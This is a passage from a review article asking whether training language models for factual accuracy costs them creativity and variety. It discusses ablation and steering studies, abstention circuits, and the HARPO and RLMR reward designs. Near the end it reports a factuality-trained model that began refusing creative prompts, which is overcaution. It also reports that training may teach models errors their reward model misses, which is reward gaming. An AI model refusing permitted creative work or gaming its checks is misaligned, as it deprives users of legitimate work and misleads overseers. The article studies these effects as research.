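The methods hardly changed convergent scores. Chain of verification mostly raised divergent scores and contrasting layers mostly lowered them, so the expected loss of creativity did not appear with every method. Most effects were small. For the largest model, contrasting layers lowered scores on the programming test by 1% or less.

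The scores are rough. The divergent score for programs rewards unusual techniques even if the program doesn't work. The divergent score for stories measures repeated phrasing, so it can't detect a clichéd plot. A shorter story also has fewer chances to repeat a phrase, so a change in length alone might produce effects of this size. Retrieval's results may be weak only because programming guides were a poor match for the problems, as Banerjee and colleagues suggest.

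A more serious gap is that they report no factuality scores. Contrasting layers may have made Llama 8B's stories 3% less varied, but they give no figure for how many false statements it prevented. They also did not isolate why chain of verification helped. They suggest that the questions lead a model to explore alternatives, but writing a second draft might do the same.

Chain of verification changes the prompts, contrasting layers changes the decoding, and retrieval changes the input, but none of them changes the model's parameters. A developer can switch all three off when a user asks for a story, whereas the effects of fine-tuning remain in the model. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about factuality training. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that contrasting layers suppresses early layers that matter for creativity. If factuality training affected the same parts of the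 network, the experiment would bear on it more directly.

### Temperature and trivia answers

Another way to change a model's output without training is to adjust its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) report that creativity and hallucination both increase as temperature rises.

One study tested four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on trivia questions that had at least three accepted answers. For each question, it sampled 50 answers from the final layer and 50 from each earlier layer tested, using a technique that lets a model answer before its last layers have run. It measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of distinct correct ones. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both. Larger models also tended to score higher on both. When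 the two measures had equal weight, an earlier layer, such as layer 8 in Llama 2 7B, often gave a better balance than the final one.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow definition of creativity. Trivia datasets often accept several names for the same thing, so a model could get credit for answering "Mark Twain" sometimes and "Samuel Clemens" at other times.

The link between variety and error also follows from how temperature works. At temperature $T$, an option that has probability $p$ at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. For example, a model choosing among three single-token answers might, at temperature 1, give 70% to a common correct answer, 20% to a rarer correct one and 10% to a wrong one. At 0.6, these become about 86%, 11% and 3%. Raising the temperature makes both the rarer correct answer and the wrong one more likely, because temperature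 changes the probabilities regardless of which answers are true.

Fine-tuning can change accuracy and variety separately. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. If fine-tuning moved that 10% to a rarer correct answer, the model would make fewer errors and its correct answers would be more varied. A trade-off between accuracy and variety when adjusting temperature therefore does not imply the same trade-off in training.

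### Storytelling in confabulated replies

Confabulated text may have qualities that writers value. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue that models confabulate partly because they tend to turn incomplete information into coherent stories. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognize stories and used its scores, from 0 to 1, to measure how storylike the replies in three dialogue datasets were.

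| Dataset | Source of the confabulated replies | Average score, confabulated | Average score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Confabulated replies were more storylike in all three datasets. But in FaithDial, the largest dataset of naturally occurring replies, people, not models, wrote the replies while chatting about a topic, and annotators marked those that the supplied source didn't support. Someone who mentions a trip they once took is telling a small story that the source is unlikely to contain. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote all the false replies, the difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

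Sui and colleagues also found that more storylike replies were more coherent, according to another automatic measure. The relationship is statistically significant, but how storylike a reply is barely helps to predict its coherence (pseudo-R² = 0.004). They caution that this does not show that storytelling causes coherence, and they did not ask readers whether confabulated replies were better to read.

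Models trained with FactTune write plainer biographies, which is consistent with the idea that storytelling and confabulation are linked. But a model that stops embellishing biographies can still write good fiction, and Sui and colleagues did not compare a model's stories before and after factuality training.

### An assertion without data

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) states outright that factuality tuning harms creative text. It claims that models fine-tuned for factuality have lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on factual questions and higher perplexity on open-ended creative tasks. The paper gives no figures, names no models and cites no study to support this claim. Even if the claim is correct, a model that predicts other people's stories less well may not write worse ones.

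They also describe the trade-off with an equation:

$$A + \alpha C = \kappa$$

In the equation $A + \alpha C = \kappa$, $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is creativity, $\alpha$ is the weight on creativity, and $\kappa$ is the model's total capacity. If the equation holds and $\kappa$ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But this trade-off is an assumption, not a proven result. Capacity might only set an upper limit, so that $A + \alpha C \le \kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a model that scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for creativity totals 0.8, which leaves room to improve both.

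Mohsin and colleagues identify a plausible way that factuality training could harm creative writing. A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact, such as someone's birthday, or because many continuations are valid, as with the opening line of a story. Training that made the model more cautious in both cases could make its stories more conventional. The paper contains no experiment to test whether factuality training does this.

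### Ordinary preference training also narrows output

A chat model might tell duller stories than its pretrained version for reasons unrelated to factuality, because general preference training can reduce variety too. With a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$ and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of preference training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

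where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability for the answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model uses each of two story openings half the time, and raters slightly prefer the first, which earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first opening becomes $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, so the model uses it 88% of the time. More preference data would not fix this, because it is what the reward calls for.

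The preferences can also favor conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers to which a pretrained model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction-following tasks. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) presented a loss of creativity as a side effect of training models to be less biased. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that the supervised and reward-based stages of fine-tuning affect variety differently.

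The later study by Jiang and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey", for a page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly compared it to a river.

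Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that 20–32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded a similarity of 0.8, because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers for comparison, and time was one of the least varied of 12 metaphor topics. Even so, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models included the river. Less common choices included a pickpocket and a glacier.

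Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so at least some of the narrowing is in what models write by default, and users can partly reverse it.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Jiang, Schaeffer and their colleagues compared only finished models, so their results can't show which part of training is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers varied in meaning after each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 16 answers per prompt. The table gives averages over 15 kinds of task, as percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

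| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from answers by only two other models. The chat model learned from more sources and lost more in preference training. Both models ended up with about the same variety. Having the reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning did not restore the variety, except for a small gain on stories.

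On story prompts, the pretrained model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 different stories, compared with about 2.6 for each finished model. Yet a judge model preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning, which had no reward for creative writing, kept nearly all their variety, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

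Some loss of variety is desirable because it comes from removing errors. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, most of the drop in variety remained in mathematics (57–64%) and in tasks with strict formatting instructions (83%), but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests. They could not separate out errors this way for stories, which have no single correct answer.

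Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output, either. Skobelev and colleagues measure uniformity with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

where $q(a)$ and $p(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ from the model and from the people it should match. Each sum is the probability that two independent answers are the same. If people choose evenly among four answers and a model chooses them with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, then $R$ is 0.52/0.25, or about 2.1, and the model effectively offers half as much choice.

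Four models were fine-tuned on human survey answers and, using a similar measure, on human-written programs. With enough data, fine-tuning made overly uniform models more varied and overly varied models more uniform. If this also applies to prose, fine-tuning on plain biographies would pull a model toward plain writing, while including stories by many different people could help preserve its range. Either effect would come from the developer's choice of examples rather than from accuracy itself.

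Answer length is another confounder. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that variety in meaning generally falls as answers get longer. Fine-tuned models still showed less variety at equal length and equal average uncertainty per token. Factuality training often makes answers shorter, so a comparison that doesn't control for length could hide a loss of variety.

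### Separating the effect of factuality rewards

Becker and colleagues found that Olmo 3's biographies became more precise after supervised fine-tuning, while Karouzos and colleagues found that the chat model's output became less varied over the same stages of general training. These findings don't show that greater accuracy reduces variety, because neither study tested a reward for factual accuracy and the general training could explain both changes.

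A factuality reward could also encourage a model to insert facts into stories, if a developer applied it to story prompts. The precision term of Chen and colleagues' reward, for example, would give 0 to a story with no checkable claims and 0.5 to a story with one true claim. Chen and colleagues trained only on requests for information, so any effect on stories would have to come through the parameters the model uses for both tasks.

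None of these studies isolates the effect of rewarding factual precision. Doing so would require training two copies of the same model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, with factual precision in the reward for only one, and then comparing the quality of their stories and the variety across many samples. The closest comparison comes from the single-objective baselines for HARPO, a method for training one model in both factual accuracy and creative writing.

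## Whether creativity and confabulation share components inside a model

Researchers can also look for a link by altering parts of a trained model and checking whether its stories and factual answers change together. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) does this with the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that the trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy is a structural property of current models. The experiments are good evidence that some parts of these two models affect both abilities, but weaker evidence that a developer can't improve one without harming the other.

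### Switching off components linked to stories

A language model keeps an internal state for each token, a vector that every layer adds to. An attention layer has several heads that each make their own addition, and a feed-forward layer makes another. Glazer and colleagues treated each head as one component, but split each feed-forward layer into quarters because switching off a whole one made the model much worse at predicting text.

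To switch off a component, they used mean ablation, which replaces its contribution with its average:

$$a_c(x) \leftarrow \bar{a}_c = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[a_c(x')\right]$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is what component $c$ adds for input $x$, and the average is over all tokens in a reference set of texts $\mathcal{D}$. For example, if the contribution were a single number instead of a vector, a component might add 2 on average but 5 during an inventive story. After ablation, it would add 2 during the story too. This removes the component's response to the particular text but keeps its usual contribution to later layers. Replacing the contribution with zero would remove both.

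Glazer and colleagues ablated one component at a time and measured the effect on two story tests. In the first, the model writes up to five sentences using three given words, and the surprise score is the average distance in meaning between neighboring sentences. In the second, CS4, the model revises stories under constraints, and GPT-4 judges the results. The researchers ranked the components on each test by how far the score fell, averaged the two ranks, and kept the top ten.

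They then ablated these components, again one at a time, while the models answered 2,000 trivia questions and 2,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Several of the ablations raised accuracy on both sets. As a control, they also ablated 200 randomly chosen components, and the reported gains were well above the range seen with those. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by less than 0.02 and answers stayed about the same length, so neither general disruption nor shorter answers can explain the gains.

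In one example, Llama named Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*. With one attention head in layer 11 ablated, it correctly named Jabba the Hutt. The model must already have stored this fact, so the ablation fixed a failure to recall it.

### What the ablation results leave out

Glazer and colleagues report only the members of the top ten whose gains exceeded the control. Even if none of the ten had any connection with accuracy, there would be a 40% chance that at least one landed in the top 5% of random gains. The reported gains are so large that luck is unlikely to explain them, but the unreported components matter for the claim that creativity and confabulation share components. The paper's examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If those are all the components that passed, about half of the ones that matter most for stories do not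 clearly reduce accuracy.

Some of the corrections also concern the form of the answer. When asked in which decade Parliament created the New Model Army, Qwen answered "1645", the right year, before ablation and "1640s" after it. When asked when a film came out in Canada, Llama answered "A 2018 film by" before ablation and gave the date after it. Most of the published examples, though, correct real errors, such as naming Italy instead of Germany as the host of the 2006 World Cup.

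Trivia answers are a narrow measure of factuality. The prompt called for a single word or phrase without offering the option to abstain, and every wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The results don't show how the same ablations would affect a biography with 20 claims, or how often a model declines to answer when it should.

### Steering toward and away from creativity

The second method, steering, adds a direction to the internal state. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of three words and had each model write stories from two prompts per set. For "petrol, diesel, pump", the creative prompt ruled out a story about filling up a vehicle, while the plain prompt asked for a coherent story that used the words naturally. The direction is the difference between the average internal states:

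$$v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{creative}}\left[\bar{h}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{plain}}\left[\bar{h}\right], \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

- $\bar{h}$ is the internal state at one chosen layer, averaged over all the tokens of a story.
- $h_t$ is the state at token $t$ of a new answer, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the state after steering.
- $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 1, the state moves by the average difference between the two kinds of story, and a negative value moves it the other way.

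| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Llama, trivia accuracy | Llama, story surprise | Qwen, trivia accuracy | Qwen, story surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Between the strongest steering away from creativity and the strongest steering toward it, accuracy fell by 10 points in Llama and 16 in Qwen, while surprise rose. But the two measures did not change in proportion. Steering Qwen away from creativity raised accuracy by 5 points and lowered surprise by about a quarter. Steering it toward creativity lowered accuracy by 11 points and raised surprise by only 5%, and at a strength of 1, accuracy fell by 7.5 points with no gain in surprise. The paper's main chart hides this imbalance because it rescales both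 measures to the same range.

Some of the lost accuracy may come simply from pushing the model into unusual states. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much, but the paper reports no such control for accuracy. General damage can't easily explain why steering in the opposite direction raised accuracy.

Glazer and colleagues also built a factuality direction from correct and incorrect trivia answers, which gave perhaps the most relevant result for factuality training. Steering toward correct answers lowered Qwen's score from 68.1 to 60.7 on a test of listing unrelated words. Llama's score on that test hardly changed, and its score for thinking up new uses for objects fell only from 19.3 to 18.3.

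### How closely the two directions align

The creativity direction and the direction from correct to wrong trivia answers had a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. For comparison, the researchers used a direction for sentiment in movie reviews, which should have little to do with either.

In Llama, the sentiment direction was close to perpendicular to both, at −0.07 for creativity and −0.13 for wrong answers. In Qwen, the figures were −0.46 and −0.39. The paper describes these controls as "near zero or negative", but a negative figure can still mean that the directions overlap, because swapping the positive and negative reviews would reverse its sign. Seemingly unrelated directions can overlap a good deal in Qwen, so 0.74 is less remarkable there than it looks.

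Removing the sentiment component from both directions leaves a similarity of about 0.69 in each model, so sentiment still explains little of the alignment. A more serious possibility is that the wrong answers came mostly from harder questions, so the direction may partly reflect uncertainty or obscurity instead of a tendency to make things up. One control direction can't rule this out.

### A shared cause, or a mode in the wrong place

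Both prompts used to find the creativity direction were requests for fiction, so the direction doesn't contrast stories with facts. The creative prompt differs mainly in its instruction to avoid the obvious. Pushing a model away from the obvious would therefore produce surprising stories and unrelated words, but also wrong trivia answers, because the obvious answer to a trivia question is usually right. Glazer and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

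On this reading, creativity and confabulation share a cause, which is a tendency to produce less likely output, much as a higher sampling temperature would. The alignment suggests that this tendency is present in wrong answers even without steering. The problem is that the model applies it to factual questions, and a model could in principle learn to apply it only to creative requests.

The steering results also suggest that the trade-off is not structural in a strong sense, because a developer could change the steering between tasks. Steering Llama at −2 for trivia and leaving it unsteered for stories would raise its trivia accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% and keep its stories as surprising as before. Glazer and colleagues propose designs that separate creative and factual modes, for instance by routing requests differently.

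In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) present evidence that the two abilities are harder to separate. They scaled up the parameters that are important when a model reads prompts such as "Surprise me" but not when it reads prompts such as "Be precise". In six models, this improved scores on the test of unrelated words but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, by 3.1 points on average. They then excluded every parameter that was also important for a sample of MMLU questions. This should have protected accuracy if the abilities used separate parameters, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points.

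That result counts against a simple division of functions among parameters. However, the method estimates a parameter's importance from its size and the strength of its input, and Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent entanglement could come from this measure. Scaling up parameters can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to creativity. In addition, a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer.

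### When a model fails to recognize what it doesn't know

Other research explains confabulation without mentioning creativity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals of whether a model can recall anything about a person, film, city or song. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they found some features that were active mostly on familiar names and others mostly on unfamiliar ones. "LeBron James" activated the first kind, and "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, activated the second.

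Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature instead made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features also affected how strongly the model attended to the name when it looked up a fact. The autoencoders came from the pretrained model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning probably repurposed an existing signal.

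Anthropic's researchers described a fuller version of this mechanism in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on their Transformer Circuits Thread. One of their examples is the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the model had to continue a bare sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology through these steps:

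1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. The unfamiliar name strengthens them further.
3. The word "sport" pushes the model toward naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweigh it.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for a question about Batkin, the model named sports seemingly at random, including chess.

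Confabulation can occur when a model recognizes a name but lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they inhibited its refusal. Suppressing these features made the model decline to answer. This explanation doesn't require a creative mode, though a well-known paper in Karpathy's field was a plausible guess.

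### Later tests of the recognition account

Steering can exaggerate how much a model relies on a feature. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated Ferrando's steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. But the steering pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When they set it near the top of its ordinary range, abstention rose by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

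They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstention, and copying the familiar-name feature reproduced 5%. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

The internal state at the name does carry useful information. Models answered questions 11.2 points more accurately when the prompt used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole internal state from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying the single feature recovered none. Recognition seems to depend on much more than the published features. The Anthropic study has a similar weakness. Its researchers needed strong interventions and say they found only part of the mechanism.

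The same caution applies to Glazer's steering, but less to the ablations, which replace a component's output with its average. A steering strength of 1 is an ordinary difference between two stories, but it may be far outside the normal range for trivia answers. Copying values between questions that a model gets right and wrong would show whether the model normally uses the creativity direction when answering trivia.

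*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each component in ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, pushed the model toward answering or abstaining. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favored abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Simply strengthening the abstention components cut the answer rate on unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised the abstention rate on answerable ones from 32% to 42%.

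A small classifier that used the components' contributions as input decided correctly whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% when the decision followed the model's own preference. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained better information about when to abstain than they used. Although the study also tested answerable questions, it explains only why models answer unanswerable ones, not why they get answerable ones wrong.

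### Which account predicts that the abilities can be separated

Glazer's experiments and the recognition studies mostly concern different errors. Ablation corrected wrong answers when the models already had the right ones stored, while the recognition studies are about why a model answers when it has nothing to recall. Each account could be right about the errors it covers, and a factuality method could affect creativity when it targets one kind of error but not the other.

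If confabulation comes from components that the model also needs for stories, weakening them to reduce confabulation will also make the model somewhat less creative, unless it can use them differently for different requests. Under the recognition account, it should be easier to reduce confabulation without affecting creativity. A more reliable signal that Michael Batkin is unknown would stop the model from inventing his sport in a factual answer, but the model wouldn't have to use that signal when writing a story about him. None of the recognition studies tested this by measuring the model's stories.

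Even on the recognition account, separating creativity from confabulation depends on the model refusing only when the user wants facts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format helped activate the "can't answer" features whatever the request. Training that strengthened this default for all requests could also make a model refuse to invent things for a story. This may be why one of the models trained by Becker and colleagues began refusing creative prompts.

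## Training one model for both accuracy and creative writing

A developer can try to avoid such refusals by making the reward depend on the request. Training would penalize statements in a summary that the source document doesn't support, but it would reward a ghost story for good prose and not penalize invention. FLAME partly did this by sorting instructions, but it wasn't designed to improve the stories.

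*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used online reinforcement learning to train small models for accuracy and creative writing at the same time. Its method rewards faithfulness to a supplied source, so its results give little evidence about the accuracy of facts that a model recalls from memory.

### One reward model for sources and prose

HARPO's reward model is a version of Qwen3 4B that Yu and colleagues trained on two tasks. In the first, it reads a source and an answer, decides whether the answer contains text the source doesn't support, and marks any such passages. The examples come from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages. A reply in the right format earns 1 point. If its verdict is also correct, the reply earns up to 1 more, depending on how closely the passages it marks overlap with those people marked. In the second task, the model picks the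 better of two pieces of writing.

On RAGTruth's test set, the trained model had an F1 score of 78.1% for detecting answers with unsupported text, compared with 74.6% for the original Qwen3 4B. It was less reliable on summaries, detecting only 61% of those with unsupported text. In a separate test of general preferences, its choices differed from people's on about two in five pairs.

### Gated and averaged rewards

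Let $u$ be the share of an answer's text that the reward model marks as unsupported, and $W$ its writing reward, which comes from a comparison with a reference answer. HARPO's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + W & \text{if } u = 0 \\ -u & \text{if } u > 0 \end{cases}$$

This reward is a gate, because writing quality counts only if the reward model finds no unsupported text. The usual alternative is a weighted sum. Yu and colleagues compared HARPO with a plain average, $(H + W)/2$, where $H$ is 1 if $u = 0$ and $-u$ otherwise. The table applies both rewards to three imaginary summaries, with $W$ between 0 and 1.

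| Summary | Unsupported text | Writing reward | Gated reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, fully supported | 0% | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Vivid, with an invented quotation | 10% | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Dull, with a wrong date | 2% | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Both rewards rank the plain summary first. On this scale, averaging can never rank an answer with marked text above one without any, because their $H$ values always differ by more than 1 and their $W$ values by at most 1.

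The two rewards rank the other summaries differently. If GRPO samples only the vivid summary and the dull one, training on the averaged reward makes the vivid one more likely, despite its invented quotation. With the gate, the dull one gets the higher reward because less of its text is unsupported.

Averaging can also penalize a plain but faithful answer. Suppose GRPO samples the plain summary, the vivid one with the invented quotation, and a third that is equally vivid but fully supported. The third scores 1.90 with the gate and 0.95 with averaging. The plain summary then scores above the group's mean with the gate (1.20 compared with 1.00). With averaging it scores below the mean (0.60 compared with 0.65), so training makes it less likely.

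HARPO uses the same formula for every prompt, so its standard technically depends on the answer, not the request. Yu and colleagues don't explain what counts as unsupported when someone asks for a story without supplying a source. If the reward model marked invented events as unsupported, the gate would withhold the writing reward from most stories. The trained models' creative writing improved, so this presumably didn't happen often.

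### Moving from stories to summaries

HARPO also changes the mix of training prompts over time. After $t$ of $T$ training steps, the share of creative prompts is

$$r(t) = 0.9\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) + 0.05$$

The share of creative prompts in the training data starts at 95%, falls to 50% two-thirds of the way through training, and ends at 5%. Yu and colleagues start with mostly creative prompts because they expect this to make early training more stable, and they keep a few until the end so that the model doesn't forget how to write stories. The creative prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest ask for summaries or for answers based on a document.

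The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B. The reward model checked 831 summaries and the answers to 2,556 questions about documents for unsupported text. The last two columns show scores on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark with 250 creative prompts and 500 difficult general ones.

| Training | Summaries with unsupported text | Document answers with unsupported text | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
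|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |
| HARPO with a constant mix of prompts | 4.1% | 1.2% | 23.7 | |
| HARPO with the order reversed | 9.6% | 1.7% | 34.3 | |

### The cost of training for faithfulness alone

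Training only for faithfulness lowered the creative writing score by 43%. This is the most direct evidence so far that a reward for avoiding unsupported statements can harm a model's creative writing. However, the score on difficult general prompts fell by 53%, so the damage wasn't specific to creative writing. The model's answers also quickly became shorter, which may have lowered both scores.

The choice of prompts could also explain the loss. The faithfulness-only model trained on summaries and document questions, while the writing-only model trained on creative prompts, so the two differed in both their prompts and their rewards. Training only on summaries might make a model worse at writing stories, whatever the reward. Training another copy on the same summaries and questions, but with the writing reward, would help separate the two causes.

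When the model was trained only for writing, the share of summaries with unsupported text more than tripled, and answers kept getting longer. But on questions about documents, the share of answers with unsupported text fell slightly, so better writing didn't always come with less faithful answers.

### Whether the gate made the difference

HARPO improved on the original model in all four columns, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off like the one Mohsin and colleagues assumed. But it lost much of the improvement in creative writing that the writing reward alone had produced.

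HARPO did much better than averaging on difficult general prompts and on summaries, where it produced about 9 unfaithful summaries compared with 31. Averaging was slightly ahead on creative writing and on document questions, with 23 unfaithful answers compared with 26, but both differences are too small to mean much.

HARPO's advantage on summaries may come from the order of the prompts rather than the gate. On summaries, document questions and creative writing, the gated reward with a constant mix of prompts did slightly worse than averaging. Yu and colleagues don't state which schedule they used for averaging. If it was the constant mix, the gate by itself brought no benefit on these three measures.

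The order of the tasks mattered. When training moved from faithful tasks to creative ones, creative writing improved further, but the model produced more unfaithful summaries than before any training. The last tasks seem to have had the most influence. Similarly, ending training with known facts protected accuracy in Dang and colleagues' experiments.

Each result comes from a single training run, but HARPO improved the scores of all five models tested (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) in all four columns, so those gains are unlikely to be luck. The comparisons with other training methods used only Qwen3 4B.

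A more serious weakness is that the same reward model scored faithfulness in training and in the final test. It fails to detect many unfaithful summaries, so the true error rates are probably higher, and training may have taught the models to make errors that it can't detect. The benchmark's own procedure scored the writing, but the reward model was trained on writing preferences from the same benchmark.

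### Checking the rules in each prompt

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, makes the standard depend more directly on the request. It combines a writing score with a language model that turns each prompt's requirements into a checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. In one example, a doctor wants to answer a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply has to open and close with particular sentences.

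If an answer fails, RLMR subtracts a penalty that is just large enough to put it below the average for its group:

$$\delta = \frac{n(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ the number that fail, $r_i$ the writing score of answer $i$, $r_{\max}$ the highest score among the failures, and $\gamma$ how far below the average the failures must score. Suppose three answers score 9, 8 and 2, and the second breaks a rule. Their average is 6.3, so ordinary GRPO would make the second answer more likely. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (3 × (8 + 1) − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the second answer's score to 4 and the average to 5, so training makes only the first answer more likely.

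Liao and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained Qwen2.5 32B on one reward at a time. Using only the checklist reward lowered its writing benchmark score from 6.1 to 5.7. Using only the writing reward lowered its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.4% to 80.4%. RLMR raised the writing benchmark score to 7.9 and IFEval accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 7.1 and 84.0% for a plain average of the two rewards.

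The human evaluation is harder to interpret because the paper reports different win rates for RLMR. The abstract gives 72.75%. The main text, with ties counted separately, gives 45.5% against the writing reward alone and 33.5% against averaging.

RLMR's rules cover length, format and content, but the method doesn't check facts against evidence. Its design could still suit factual requirements, because a checklist written for each prompt can include accuracy for one request and omit it for another.

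### Recovering variety with a prompt

HARPO and RLMR reward the quality of each answer, so a model trained with them can still write nearly the same good story every time. Verbalized sampling, a 2025 prompting method that requires no further training, is meant to recover the variety that models lose because raters prefer familiar text. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the developer asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

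Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that asked for many answers without probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B's coverage was 93.8% with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with the other prompt. GPT-4o's coverage was 87.2% with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the other prompt.

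A prompt that asks for five different answers suits a request for jokes better than a question about someone's birthday, where at least four of the answers must be wrong. A developer can reserve the prompt for creative requests.

### Written rules for fact and fiction

Developers also publish rules about when their models may invent things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires factual claims to be correct. It instructs models to leave out inessential details that are uncertain, and it ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. It makes an exception when a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, such as in creative writing or role-play. For example, a model may make up government statistics if a user requests them for a satirical article.

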